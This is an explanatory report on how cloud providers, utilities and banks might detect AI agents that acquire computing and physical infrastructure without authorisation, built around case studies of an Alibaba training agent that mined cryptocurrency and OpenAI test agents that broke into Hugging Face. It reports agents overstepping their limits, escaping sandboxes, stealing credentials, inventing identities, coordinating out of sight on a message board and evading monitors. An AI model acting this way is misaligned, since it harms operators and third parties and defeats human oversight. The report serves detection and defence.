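# Early Warning Signs That an AI System Is Acquiring Physical Infrastructure

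## What acquiring infrastructure means and what traces it leaves

An AI system acquires infrastructure when it obtains lasting use of computing power, hardware, electricity, premises or supply contracts beyond what its operators authorised. The idea comes from research on loss of control, which studies how AI systems might come to run with nobody able to stop them. An AI model needs a machine to run on, and whoever owns the machine can ordinarily switch the model off. A copy is much harder to switch off if it runs on servers the developer does not own, under an account the developer does not know about. A copy in a building with its own chips and electricity contract is harder still.

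To acquire physical infrastructure, an AI system needs other people to rent out servers, sell chips, lease space and connect power. These suppliers all keep records for reasons unrelated to AI. The hope behind early warning is that one of them would notice something odd while the acquisition was still small.

The word "lasting" in the definition excludes an AI agent (an AI model that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a browser, a command line or a payment account) that borrows a spare processor for ten minutes. The word "authorised" excludes ordinary purchasing. An agent may rent a server because its operator told it to, however strange the order looks from outside. The definition also excludes people who use AI to steal computing power. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a study of how outsiders could detect uncontrolled AI from open sources,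 makes the same distinction between malicious use and loss of control. Sellers can't see whether an acquisition is lasting or authorised. A cloud provider sees an account, a payment and a workload, but not what the customer allowed its AI to do.

In this report, a watcher is an organisation whose ordinary business lets it see part of an acquisition, such as a cloud provider, an electricity utility or a bank. An indicator is a kind of event that, if observed, would be a reason to think unauthorised acquisition more likely. An indication is a documented instance of an indicator. For example, a warehouse drawing as much power at four in the morning as at noon is an indicator, and meter readings showing that a particular warehouse did so in March are an indication.

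### Why an AI system would seek resources

The oldest argument for expecting AI systems to acquire resources is that resources are useful for nearly any goal. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to acquire resources unless their designers counteracted the tendency. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013) gives the example of a chess robot, which needs computing power to run its algorithms and would benefit from money for chess books and tutors, so it develops subgoals of getting more of both. Philosophers call these convergent instrumental goals because they would be useful to agents with very different final goals.

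Researchers disagree about how much this predicts. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, formalises the claim for an idealised agent with randomly generated goals and finds some truth in it. He also proves that one often cannot rank an agent's options by the power they bring without knowing its goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that an agent will not necessarily pursue something just because it would be useful. Money would serve many of his own goals, he observes, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it. However, he is disputing the claim that AI agents would seek power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, and an agent could rent a few extra servers without so strong a motive.

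Current AI systems may acquire resources for a more mundane reason, which is to finish their assigned tasks. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, studied agents inside four leading AI companies in early 2026, and 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) explains the motive. Developers train models to finish tasks by almost any available means, and the tasks come with a limited computing budget, so taking more computing power can help an agent finish. In one case, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 was told to use an older model through an account that turned out to have no credit left. Opus searched online for somebody offering a free model and used that. If this is the usual motive, the first unauthorised acquisitions will probably be small and tied to some routine job, which makes them easy to mistake for ordinary work.

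### Two routes

An agent can acquire infrastructure without authorisation while running outside its developer's control or while doing a job that somebody gave it. An agent outside its developer's control, perhaps after copying itself to a server elsewhere, has no legitimate account, so it must invent a customer or steal a real one's credentials. The second case involves delegated purchasing, in which an agent buys with money and authority from a person or company. The agent exceeds its mandate, for example by ordering more capacity than anyone asked for or by continuing to pay for servers after the task has ended. In this case, the customer's name, bank account and trading history are all real.

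Bollinger and colleagues describe two threat models that roughly match the two routes. In the first, a "power-seeking agent" escapes its developer and gathers computing power, money and physical infrastructure. In the second, "institutional compromise", an authorised system pursues its assigned goal further than the institution intended. They judge that institutional compromise requires only abilities that AI systems already have, and that outsiders would find it harder to detect because all of the system's access is permitted. An authorised system could also move from the second threat model to the first by starting to acquire outside resources that nobody gave it. Bollinger and colleagues want monitoring designed to detect this shift, because that is when an internal problem begins to leave external traces.

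A small accident illustrates the delegated route. *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* (Cross, 2026) describes a May 2026 incident in which an agent with direct access to its operator's Amazon Web Services account was given the job of scanning a hobbyist network. It started five servers with 48 virtual processors each, for work that a server costing $5 to $10 a month could have done. The bill came to $6,531.30 in 24 hours, which Amazon later cut to $1,894. This barely counts as acquisition, if at all, because the use lasted a day and the operator had set no spending limit for the agent to exceed. But Amazon saw a genuine customer start five servers, and it would have seen the same thing if the agent had deliberately overreached.

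### The steps and who would see them

An acquisition can involve up to five steps, not necessarily in order. The indicators in the table are based on what each record contains. Nobody has been able to test them against a real acquisition by an AI.

| Step | Counterparty | Records it keeps | What those records could show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using computers already at hand | The developer or employer that owns them | Job logs, network logs, internal usage accounts | A running job that no employee started or can explain |
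| Obtaining outside servers | Cloud providers, rental firms, sellers of access to AI models | Account details, payment method, usage history | A new account with thin identity details and heavy, constant use from the first day |
| Obtaining money | Customers or victims, banks, payment firms, cryptocurrency exchanges | Transactions, customer files, suspicious activity reports (confidential reports that banks must send to the authorities) | Income from many strangers, with nearly all spending on computing and none on wages |
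| Obtaining a legal identity or human helpers | Company registries, freelance platforms, the helpers themselves | Filings, names of directors and beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control a company), contracts, messages | A director who cannot describe the business, or workers who have never spoken to their employer |
| Obtaining hardware, premises and power | Chip distributors, landlords, electricity utilities | Invoices, serial numbers, leases, connection requests, meter readings | A months-old company buying large numbers of AI chips, or a heavy load that stays flat day and night |

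The easiest step for an agent is to use computers it already has access to, as an Alibaba agent did when it mined cryptocurrency during training. This is also the step where whoever is watching has the most information, because the operator can compare what the agent did with what it was supposed to do. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a rogue deployment, meaning a set of agents that run without their operators' knowledge or permission. METR concluded that small rogue deployments were plausible but highly robust ones were not. According to 80,000 Hours, an agent could use about as much computing power as the employee it works for and escape a casual look. To survive an investigation, though, it would have to keep transcripts, cloud records, credentials and command histories consistent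 with one story, and the agents METR studied made obvious mistakes when they tried this kind of concealment.

Once the agent goes outside, it can spend very little. Instead of renting accelerators, the chips (usually GPUs) built for the calculations that AI models need, it can pay a company for access to a model that already runs on them. Bollinger and colleagues estimate that a very active agent might generate 5 million tokens (word fragments) a day at a cost of around $75. That bill is too small to draw a provider's attention. The researchers still regard the sellers of model access as the best place to watch, since advanced reasoning passes through a small number of companies, but the experts they interviewed warned that a rogue agent's usage is hard to tell from legitimate automated traffic.

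An AI system could also steal computing access instead of paying for it. The Ukrainian news report *Найбільшою перешкодою для розвитку ШІ є оплата обчислень* (Сизов, 2026), on computing costs as an obstacle for rogue agents, describes an autonomous AI hacker that spent two weeks trying to steal access to Amazon's model service from the AI company Perplexity. The attempt failed, and people appear to have directed the hacker. If it had succeeded, the first unusual record would probably have been Perplexity's bill.

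Of the steps in acquiring infrastructure, agents have done worst at earning money honestly. When METR's testers gave Anthropic's Opus 4.7 four days, internet access and $5,000, with instructions to make as much money as possible, it made nothing in any of four runs, according to 80,000 Hours. Taking money may come more easily. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that on 26 June 2026 an internal OpenAI model that was updating a cryptocurrency trading app failed to get the free tokens it needed for testing, so it used somebody's funded wallet without permission. The tokens belonged to a test network and had little real value. But *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) argues that real cryptocurrency converts so easily into goods and services that getting it is practically the same as getting resources in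 general. The difficulty agents have in earning money helps somewhat with early warning, because an agent that cannot earn money must steal or divert it, and its victims, unlike satisfied customers, have a reason to complain.

Larger purchases require a name, and an AI system is not a legal person, so it would need a false identity, a willing human or a shell company (a registered company with little or no business of its own). Agents have already done parts of this. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) recounts METR's 2023 tests, in which models persuaded people to solve CAPTCHAs (the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots) by claiming to have impaired vision. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* covers later tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which models invented identities and tried to trick real people into adding malware to a software project. Bollinger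 and colleagues describe an agent with the task of publishing an app in Apple's store that made up a phone number when it could have asked its operators for the right one, and nobody noticed until researchers read the logs afterwards. This example is less dramatic but may matter more, because many registration forms ask for such details.

Hardware, premises and power take the longest to acquire and involve the most outsiders, but the purchases can still go unnoticed. A server with eight Nvidia H100 accelerators draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so a room with twenty such servers would use roughly 200 kilowatts before cooling, about the load of a large supermarket. The buyer would look like an ordinary commercial customer to the utility and like one of many small firms to the hardware distributor.

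Detecting these traces depends on access to records. Bollinger and colleagues assess twelve traces and rate procurement records and regulatory filings as easy to collect but only moderately useful. Evidence that an AI system is making unexpected connections or copying itself across outside infrastructure would be far more useful, but they think open-source researchers have little chance of seeing it unless regulators can access the providers' data.

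### METR's 2024 threat model

In July 2023, METR described what it called autonomous replication and adaptation, in which an AI agent acquires resources, copies itself and copes with new obstacles. According to Сизов, METR thought this was unlikely to happen soon because models at the time struggled with long tasks. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) lists some of the steps involved, including earning money through freelance work or cybercrime and spending it on more computing power.

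METR's 2024 "rogue replication" threat model identified no decisive barrier that would stop a large population of such agents if they were competent. They could get money through fraud. Lacking a legal identity would make it harder to buy accelerators, but they could use shell companies to pass basic know-your-customer checks (a seller's verification of who its customer is), or buy gaming GPUs, which shops sell to anyone. If they spread themselves over many small sites, the authorities would have to find each site separately. Each obstacle has a known way around it, but that does not mean any one agent would get around them all.

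METR then gave the threat lower priority. The debate that year suggests why. Participants doubted the consequences more than the feasibility. Rogue agents would have far fewer accelerators than the leading AI companies and would fall behind them unless the companies slowed down. Growth would also make the agents easier to detect, since more copies need more accounts, payments and electricity. Some participants worried more about what an AI could do inside its developer with the access it already had. The models were also still far from capable enough. In August 2025 *The AI Risk Spectrum* put GPT-5 at a 50 per cent success rate on software tasks that take a person about 2 hours and 17 minutes, against an estimated threshold of weeks.

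That last reason is now weaker. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), by the spring of 2026 agents were completing software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to check. They remained much weaker at strategic judgement and stealth. In May, Palisade Research's *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) demonstrated this under test conditions. In the summer, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined the hack. By 30 September, METR's president had testified at a US Senate hearing on rogue AI (Painter (2026), in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). METR had meanwhile turned its attention to agents that might run unnoticed on their developers'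 machines, and it expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months. Progress on the money step looks slower. Сизов reports that finding and paying for computing power may be what holds rogue agents back for now.

### What has and has not happened by December 2026

Agents have used computing power and tokens that nobody gave them, broken into other organisations' systems and, in tests, copied themselves to other machines. No AI system is known to have secretly bought accelerators, leased premises or contracted for electricity on its own behalf. In June 2026, METR knew of no agents that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. Bollinger and colleagues could not check their methods against a real case of lost control because nobody had confirmed one.

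Both statements predate the Hugging Face break-in, so they cannot settle the question for the rest of the year. In the later incidents, engineers contained the damage by switching the models off, as Сизов notes. This is reassuring because it means the agents still depended on machines that their developers controlled.

The absence of known cases is decent evidence against a large hidden deployment at the companies METR examined, because METR found that agents could not hide one from an active investigation. It is much weaker evidence against small deployments. METR's assessment covered four companies over one month, the companies could withhold details, and hardly anyone is looking outside those companies.

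### Why rare events produce mostly false alarms

Suppose that a cloud provider has 1,000,000 accounts and that rogue agents hold 10 of them. Suppose also that a test catches 90 per cent of the rogue accounts and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones. All these numbers are invented, and the real number of rogue accounts may be zero. The test then yields

- 10 × 0.90 = 9 true alerts
- 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000 false alarms

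Only about one alert in 1,100 is genuine. If checking an alert takes an hour, the provider needs more than five years of one analyst's working time to find nine accounts. The problem is the low base rate, not a bad test. The base rate is the share of all accounts examined that are genuine cases, which here is one in 100,000. An alert makes an account about 90 times more likely to be a genuine case, but the probability is still small because it started so low.

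A second test of the same quality removes most of the false alerts, provided that its errors are independent of the first test's. It keeps 90 per cent of the 9 true alerts from the first test and 1 per cent of the 10,000 false ones, which leaves about 8 true and 100 false. Roughly one alert in 13 is then genuine, and a fraud team could check them all in a few weeks. Proposals to combine data from banks, cloud providers and utilities rely on this reasoning.

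Real signals are seldom independent, because one harmless cause can set off several alarms. A new AI start-up, for example, might have a new cloud account, request many accelerators at once, use a bank account with no history, and have been registered only last month. A cloud provider, a bank and a registry might each find this odd, yet together they would have learned little more than that the company is new. If the second test flagged half of the harmless accounts that the first had flagged (again an invented figure), it would leave 8 true alerts among 5,000 false ones, and the analyst would be little better off than before.

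Different checks also tend to miss the same cases. A bank and a cloud provider may both rely on the same registry entry or the same passport-checking firm, so a forgery good enough for one will usually pass the other, and two clean results then provide about as much evidence as one. A second check adds most when it can fail only for a different reason. For example, after an alert about unusual server use, an investigator may learn more by calling the company's named director than by rechecking its paperwork.

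## An Alibaba training agent that mined cryptocurrency

The best-known case of an agent taking computing power from its own developer appears in *Let It Flow* (Wang, Xu, An and colleagues, 2025). The paper describes how a team affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba built ROME, a model for writing software and carrying out other long tasks with tools. In a subsection on training data, about a page long, it reports that an agent on the team's training servers used accelerators to mine cryptocurrency. Miners do the calculations that keep a cryptocurrency's ledger in order and receive new coins in return.

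ROME is a small model with 30 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), of which it uses about 3 billion at a time. It solved 57.4 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real software bugs, close to the score of OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini. The last stage of its training was reinforcement learning, in which a model repeatedly attempts tasks and a program rewards the attempts that pass the tests. Each attempt ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment where the agent could run commands, and the system could run tens of thousands of sandboxes at once.

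According to Wang and colleagues, no task included mining or required it. They also saw attempts to reach other machines on the internal network. In what they call the most striking instance, the agent opened a reverse SSH tunnel to an outside address. Such a tunnel starts inside a protected network and lets an outside computer send commands back in, so a firewall that blocks only incoming connections does not stop it. Engineers also use these tunnels for legitimate remote maintenance. The paper does not give the number of accelerators, the hours of mining, the value of any coins or the owner of the outside address.

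### How the team traced the alerts

Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall service flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers, including traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining. Flagging them required only a log of which server had contacted which address and when, plus a rule about what training servers should not do, and no knowledge of AI.

The team had not learned of the problem from its own training graphs, and accelerator use would have been a poor indicator of mining. In this kind of training, chip use jumps when a batch of attempts starts and falls while the last slow ones finish. The team's software fills some of the lulls with other training work, but mining during the remaining lulls would be harder to spot than on a server with a steady load.

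The team first suspected a misconfigured rule for outgoing traffic or a break-in. But the violations kept recurring at irregular times over several training runs. To see this pattern, the team needed past alerts that it could compare with the dates of each run.

The engineers then compared the times of the alerts with their system records and training traces. The suspicious traffic coincided with specific episodes (single attempts at a task) in which the agent had called tools and run code. The comparison required synchronized clocks and a record of where each episode was running. The match is not strong evidence on its own, because this kind of agent routinely runs code. With thousands of episodes under way, an alert at a random moment would coincide with many of them, and Wang and colleagues do not say how many similar episodes set off no alert. Their stronger evidence is the model logs,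 which recorded the agent issuing the commands that produced the traffic.

A cloud provider could not normally trace firewall alerts to a customer's AI agent, but here the provider and the customer belonged to the same corporate group. With an outside customer, Alibaba Cloud would have had the alerts but no training traces or model logs, and it would have had to ask the customer to investigate. Identifying the agent took more than one training run, but the exact time is unknown because the paper dates neither the first alert nor the identification.

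### Intruder, agent or planted instruction

The team's first guess was sensible. Criminals often break into cloud servers to mine cryptocurrency, and Trend Micro, a security company, has documented such campaigns against Alibaba's servers. Known cases of an AI agent mining on its own are very rare, so a human intruder is a much more likely explanation for any given mining alert.

The usual repair, which Alibaba Cloud recommends to customers, is to find the abnormal processes and connections, isolate the server, remove the miner and any back doors, and then strengthen security. This doesn't stop a training agent from starting another miner on the clean server in the next episode. Alerts that return after a thorough clean-up are therefore some reason to suspect an agent, although an intruder with an undiscovered way in would produce the same pattern.

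Investigators can also look for how an attacker might have gained access. According to Microsoft, a typical attack of this kind begins with stolen credentials that carry the right to create virtual machines. Using them may leave an unusual login in the logs, whereas an agent already working on the server needs no login. However, a missing login proves little if the logs are incomplete. A more direct test would be to pause the training job and leave the servers running. If the alerts stopped with the agent and resumed when it restarted, an outsider would be unlikely to be the cause. Wang and colleagues do not report trying this.

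Even if a log shows that the agent issued the commands, a person could have planted the idea. Chang (2026), in *China sounds alarm over AI ‘skills’ that evade guard rails*, reports that CNCERT, China's cybersecurity response centre, warned in June about malicious "skills", which are add-ons for AI agents. Some of them trick users into running mining software. Wang and colleagues rule out task prompts that requested mining, but they don't say whether they checked the files and software packages that the agent read. Many of their tasks came from public code repositories. They later built safety exercises with malicious files hidden in repositories, so they clearly took this risk seriously.

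The same confusion arose on a larger scale that summer, when the "attacker" that broke into Hugging Face turned out to be OpenAI's models, according to the Cloud Security Alliance.

### Why the agent did it

Wang and colleagues call the behaviours "instrumental side effects" of tool use under reinforcement learning. This could mean that the agent sought money or computing power because they would help with its task, as the theory of convergent instrumental goals predicts, or only that training happened to produce some odd behaviour. The explanation is an inference, because the paper includes no excerpt from the agent's reasoning and no figures on whether the behaviour became more common during training. The reward scheme does not show which reading is correct either. The agent earned a reward only when its work passed the tests. Wang and colleagues say that the tasks did not require mining,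 but they do not say whether mining could have helped the agent pass.

It is not certain that the agent was ROME, because the passage says only "the agent". One reader raised this under *The first confirmed instance of an LLM going rogue for instrumental reasons*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The passage appears in the part of the paper about preparing data, and larger models, including Anthropic's Claude, had produced examples for ROME to learn from, so the agent could have been one of those models. However, the passage refers repeatedly to reinforcement learning, which was a stage of ROME's own training.

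Another comment on the same post quotes a follow-up on X, attributed to Alibaba, that describes the model's task as a security audit of a server with abnormal processor use. According to the follow-up, the model "went off-script" and simulated a miner to create a suspicious process. If so, the agent overstepped its task but was not trying to earn anything, and the incident would barely count as infrastructure acquisition. This account is consistent with the statement that nobody asked for mining, but it does not obviously explain the tunnel or the probing of the internal network. The wallet address to which the miner sent its coins would be useful evidence, since a miner set up for show does not need a working wallet, but the paper does not mention one.

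Press accounts are often more confident than the paper:

- grith's *Alibaba's AI Agent Hijacked GPUs and Dug Reverse SSH Tunnels*, from a security vendor, has the agent deciding that more resources would help it meet its training objectives. It also has the agent entering cloud billing accounts. Neither claim is in the paper. The LessWrong post supplies a similar motive.
- SC Media dates the alerts to 3–7 March. That cannot be right, because the paper had already appeared in December 2025. "Late 2025", the date in Crypto News Australia's *Alibaba-Linked AI Agent ROME Attempts Crypto Mining and Network Tunnelling During Training*, is plausible, but the paper gives no date at all.
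- According to Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment*, the behaviour did not occur in the training stage. Wang and colleagues wrote only that training curves were not what alerted them.
- In Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026), alarms went off and ROME "was stopped". The paper describes violations that kept recurring after the first alarm.

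The number of reports adds little to the evidence because they all trace back to one page of one paper. OECD's *Alibaba AI Agent ROME Engages in Unauthorized Crypto Mining and Network Tunneling* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, mentions an unrelated wrongful-death lawsuit that also appears in Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026), published the same day. The entry was probably a summary of that article or a similar one.

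The Axios article came out on 7 March, more than two months after the paper. During that time, hardly anyone outside the company discussed the developer's own public report that an agent had misused the company's accelerators.

### How cloud providers detect mining

Cryptocurrency mining is one of the easier misuses of a server to recognise. Most miners join a pool, a group that shares the work and splits the coins. The mining program must keep contacting the pool to collect work and submit results, and the addresses of many pools are known. Alibaba Cloud alerts customers to this contact and lets them block it. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, advises customers to look for connections to unfamiliar addresses and for sustained processor use that their normal operations don't explain. Electricity utilities look for similarly steady power use when searching for hidden mining operations.

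Miners have learned to hide these signs. Datadog's *Detect and Stop Unauthorized Cryptomining in Your Cloud Workloads* describes attackers who spread the work over hundreds of small software containers, so that no single one shows a spike, and who encrypt their traffic to the pool. Alibaba Cloud's security team found a criminal group using a program that hides the miner from the server's list of running processes. Alibaba Cloud notes that the customer may still see processor use jump in the cloud console, while the server lists nothing that could explain it. An AI agent with full control of a rented server could also falsify its records, but would find it much harder to alter the provider's measurements.

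According to another Trend Micro report, thieves who mine on ordinary processors earn very little from each one, so they take over as many machines as they can. A sudden burst of new servers is therefore suspicious. If the victim's account adds servers automatically when demand rises, a higher bill may be the first sign of the mining.

Each sign misleads on its own. A scientific simulation also keeps processors busy for days, and a miner can rename its files. Sysdig, which sells cloud security software, recommends combining processor use and contact with mining pools with checks for known mining programs and the commands that launch them. In April 2026, Datadog replaced a rule that relied on launch commands alone with one that combines several signs, according to its *Crypto miner process observed*.

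### If the stolen chips ran an AI model

An agent seeking independence would benefit more from running a copy of itself than from mining a small amount of cryptocurrency. The comparison below is based on how miners and AI models work, not on measurements of stolen servers.

| Sign | A miner | An AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Contact with a mining pool | Frequent | None |
| Programs on the server | Mining software, which a training server has no reason to run | Standard software for running models, which an AI company's servers run anyway |
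| Processor use | High and steady, since idle time earns nothing | Uneven if the model serves one agent, high if it serves many |
| New servers | As many as the thief can get | Possibly only one |
| Bill | Grows with every server added | Modest on a rented server, unchanged on chips the developer already pays for |
| Unexplained connections to outside addresses | Yes | Yes, if the model works with anything outside |

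The number of servers may be the biggest difference, because a copy of ROME, or even of a much larger model, doesn't need the hundreds of machines that make a mining theft conspicuous. ROME has 30 billion parameters. Stored at two bytes each, they take up 60 gigabytes, which fits in the 80 gigabytes of memory on one Nvidia H100 accelerator. The largest model named among ROME's teachers has 480 billion parameters and would need 960 gigabytes, or two servers with eight H100s each. It would fit on one server at one byte per parameter, which usually reduces accuracy somewhat.

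If the agent on Alibaba's servers had started a second copy of a model instead of a miner, the firewall would have had no mining traffic to flag. The tunnel and the attempts to reach internal machines could still have set off alerts, because those rules check where a server connects, whatever it is computing. Such rules work well on a training server, which should need to contact only a short list of addresses. A provider cannot impose the same list on all its customers, who have good reasons to connect to almost anywhere.

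## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face. People at OpenAI had first noticed agents misbehaving on the company's research systems in late May, more than six weeks earlier. OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, gives dates for most of the signals and responses, so readers can measure how long it took to recognize the problem. This isn't possible with the Alibaba paper.

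The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses for customers to measure the models' full ability. It intended each agent to work alone and without internet access, but let them install software through Artifactory, a program that stores software packages and can fetch them from the internet. An unreleased research model did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released that month, also took part.

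### What each company noticed

The trouble began in training, before the tests. On 12 May, an agent that was missing a file it needed left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, turning Artifactory into an improvised message board. By 26 May, agents had also found a way onto the internet.

| Date | Signal | Who saw it | What they took it for | Days until 19 July |
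|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | Message board activity and forbidden internet access | An internal team at OpenAI | Unknown | About 54 |
| 27 June | A scan of the research network | A monitoring tool, then on-call staff | Test agents misusing Artifactory, with no need to stop the test | 22 |
| 4–5 July | Artifactory overloaded and offline, with a user account that nobody had authorised | Monitoring systems, then incident responders | Damage to one program, which a repair would fix | 14 |
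| 11–13 July | An intrusion into production servers | Hugging Face | An outside attacker using an unknown AI model | 6 to 8 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face's public disclosure | OpenAI | A supplier's breach that might have exposed OpenAI's data | 3 |
| 19 July | Unusual requests involving access rights | A monitoring tool, then responders | Test agents out of bounds and, a day later, the Hugging Face intruders | 0 |

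OpenAI has not explained how the team that saw the message board in May interpreted it, or whom the team told. In a shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI admits that it escalated early warnings poorly. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know the board existed.

The 27 June alert was the best chance to stop the agents. The tool had flagged a port sweep, in which a program tries many connections on a network to see which ones are open. On-call staff correctly traced the sweep to agents in an ExploitGym run that were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route into the network, but advised that the run could continue. OpenAI doesn't explain why. Staff probably saw the sweep as normal because a hacking test is expected to produce them. By then the agents had held administrator rights in Artifactory for about a day, which nobody discovered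 until 5 July.

Workload may have contributed. According to The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*, which relays reporting by Reuters, OpenAI often runs many tests at once, and employees sometimes struggle to keep up with the data. The system that runs the tests had no monitoring by default. An OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that the reports contained "several inaccuracies" but did not name any.

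Late on 4 July, the agents' traffic crashed Artifactory. Responders took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt it and reported the flaw to JFrog, its developer. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem and resumed the tests on 7 July. OpenAI had closed one route to the internet, but agents stuck on impossible tasks still had the same reason to look for another. They were back on the internet just after midnight on 8 July. Similarly, the miner on Alibaba's servers kept returning because the agent that started it was still running.

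METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examined what happened next. Roughly 1,200 agents used the rebuilt message board between 8 and 13 July and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. These were a small share of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched, but over 90 per cent of those active on the board during the attack took part. The figures are estimates because the three investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and relied on AI agents to read most of the material. OpenAI's response was outside their remit, so the explanation of why its staff did not act sooner comes almost entirely from the company.

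Hugging Face noticed the intrusion while it was happening. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits an AI system that sorts security alerts and connected several of them. The company published a fuller account on 27 July. According to noze's summary, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), several security tools produced signals during the attack, but nobody raised their priority, so the full picture did not emerge in time. Hugging Face cut off the intruders on 13 July, more than two days after they first extracted secrets from its servers. Most of this happened over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages somebody within minutes on any day of the week.

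### How OpenAI recognised its own agents

When Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, it knew an autonomous AI system had carried it out, but not which model or who was running it. It thought the model might be a commercial one with its safeguards broken, or an open-weight one that anybody can download. It also informed law enforcement. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

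The alert that led to recognition came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, when a monitoring tool picked up odd requests from agents in later tests. These agents were attacking OpenAI's own research systems, not Hugging Face. Responders began stopping the tests five and a half hours later, at 17:37. In the meantime, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool.

On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had kept in an outside account. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in to its systems. Hugging Face's investigators had separately found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same outside account. This match was far more convincing than any of the earlier alerts, because two unrelated investigations were unlikely to find the same secret credentials by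 chance. OpenAI announced the incident the next day.

The alerts of 27 June and 19 July were 22 days apart, and the link to Hugging Face was found a day later. Finding out who was responsible took little of that time, because on-call staff traced the port sweep to the test agents in their first investigation. Alibaba's engineers needed more than one training run to identify what was responsible in their case. Throughout the 22 days, OpenAI's staff knew that agents had misused Artifactory but did not treat it as a reason to stop them permanently.

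Recognizing the incident also took some luck. If the later agents had left OpenAI's own systems alone, there might have been no alert on 19 July. If Hugging Face had kept quiet, OpenAI might have taken the credentials for ordinary leaked passwords. A duty to report such incidents would make recognition depend less on the victim's willingness to speak.

OpenAI has since connected its monitors, which read the agents' written reasoning, to a system that pages staff. After the most severe alerts, responders must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule addresses the failure on 27 June, when the run continued despite a genuine alert. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. The estimate probably overstates how well the monitoring would work in future incidents, because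 the company improved its techniques with this incident in mind.

### What the agents obtained

Some of what the agents took counts as infrastructure, although none of it was physical:

- **Accounts.** On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and shared them on the board. From 9 to 13 July, agents also stored files in somebody's account at a service that OpenAI calls "Organization 1". According to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, OpenAI counted four accounts on four outside services.
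- **Hosted services.** The agents took over a program that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, was running there, and used it as a base for the attack.
- **Servers.** They ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained full control of at least one.
- **Cloud resources at OpenAI.** On 19 July, agents created load balancers, which direct internet traffic to a group of machines, in OpenAI's own cloud account.

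In an earlier episode, agents came closer to setting up their own infrastructure. On 26 May, agents in an unrelated training task found six exposed Hugging Face credentials and used them to publish a small relay program on Hugging Face's hosting service. Within minutes they were searching the web through it. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July intrusion. Hugging Face would have seen what looked like an ordinary user publishing a small app, and OpenAI's report mentions no alert at either company.

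The agents used credentials that people had left exposed and systems that other customers were already paying for. According to everything OpenAI and METR have published, they did not rent anything or obtain money, hardware, premises or electricity, so banks, company registries and utilities would have had nothing to notice. Modal and Organization 1 could in principle have seen the activity, but it took place inside a real customer's program and a real user's account. OpenAI says it found the activity at both companies through its own investigation and does not mention a warning from either.

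It is doubtful whether any of this was lasting. The models stayed on OpenAI's machines, and the agents left a program on Hugging Face's servers to carry out their commands. Many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, and the attack then slowed. However, some of the access still worked after the agents that gained it had stopped. On 19 July, agents running a different model found key material that earlier agents had left in Artifactory's storage, and used it to become administrators again. An investigator who checked only whether the original agents were still running would have missed the remaining access.

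### METR's study of four AI companies

Two months before the break-in, METR published its study of rogue deployments at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to confidential information about how they used them. METR assessed what the agents could do, whether they would attempt harmful actions, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them.

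METR measured ability with six benchmarks and eight open-ended tasks, one of which was to hack METR's own systems. It collected real incidents, including some that the companies had reported privately, to judge whether agents would misbehave. To test the safeguards, METR researcher David Rein spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a hostile AI. He disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, but METR judged that the monitors would have caught him almost at once if they had been able to read his notes and brainstorming. An AI model's equivalent of those notes is its written reasoning, which a company can monitor.

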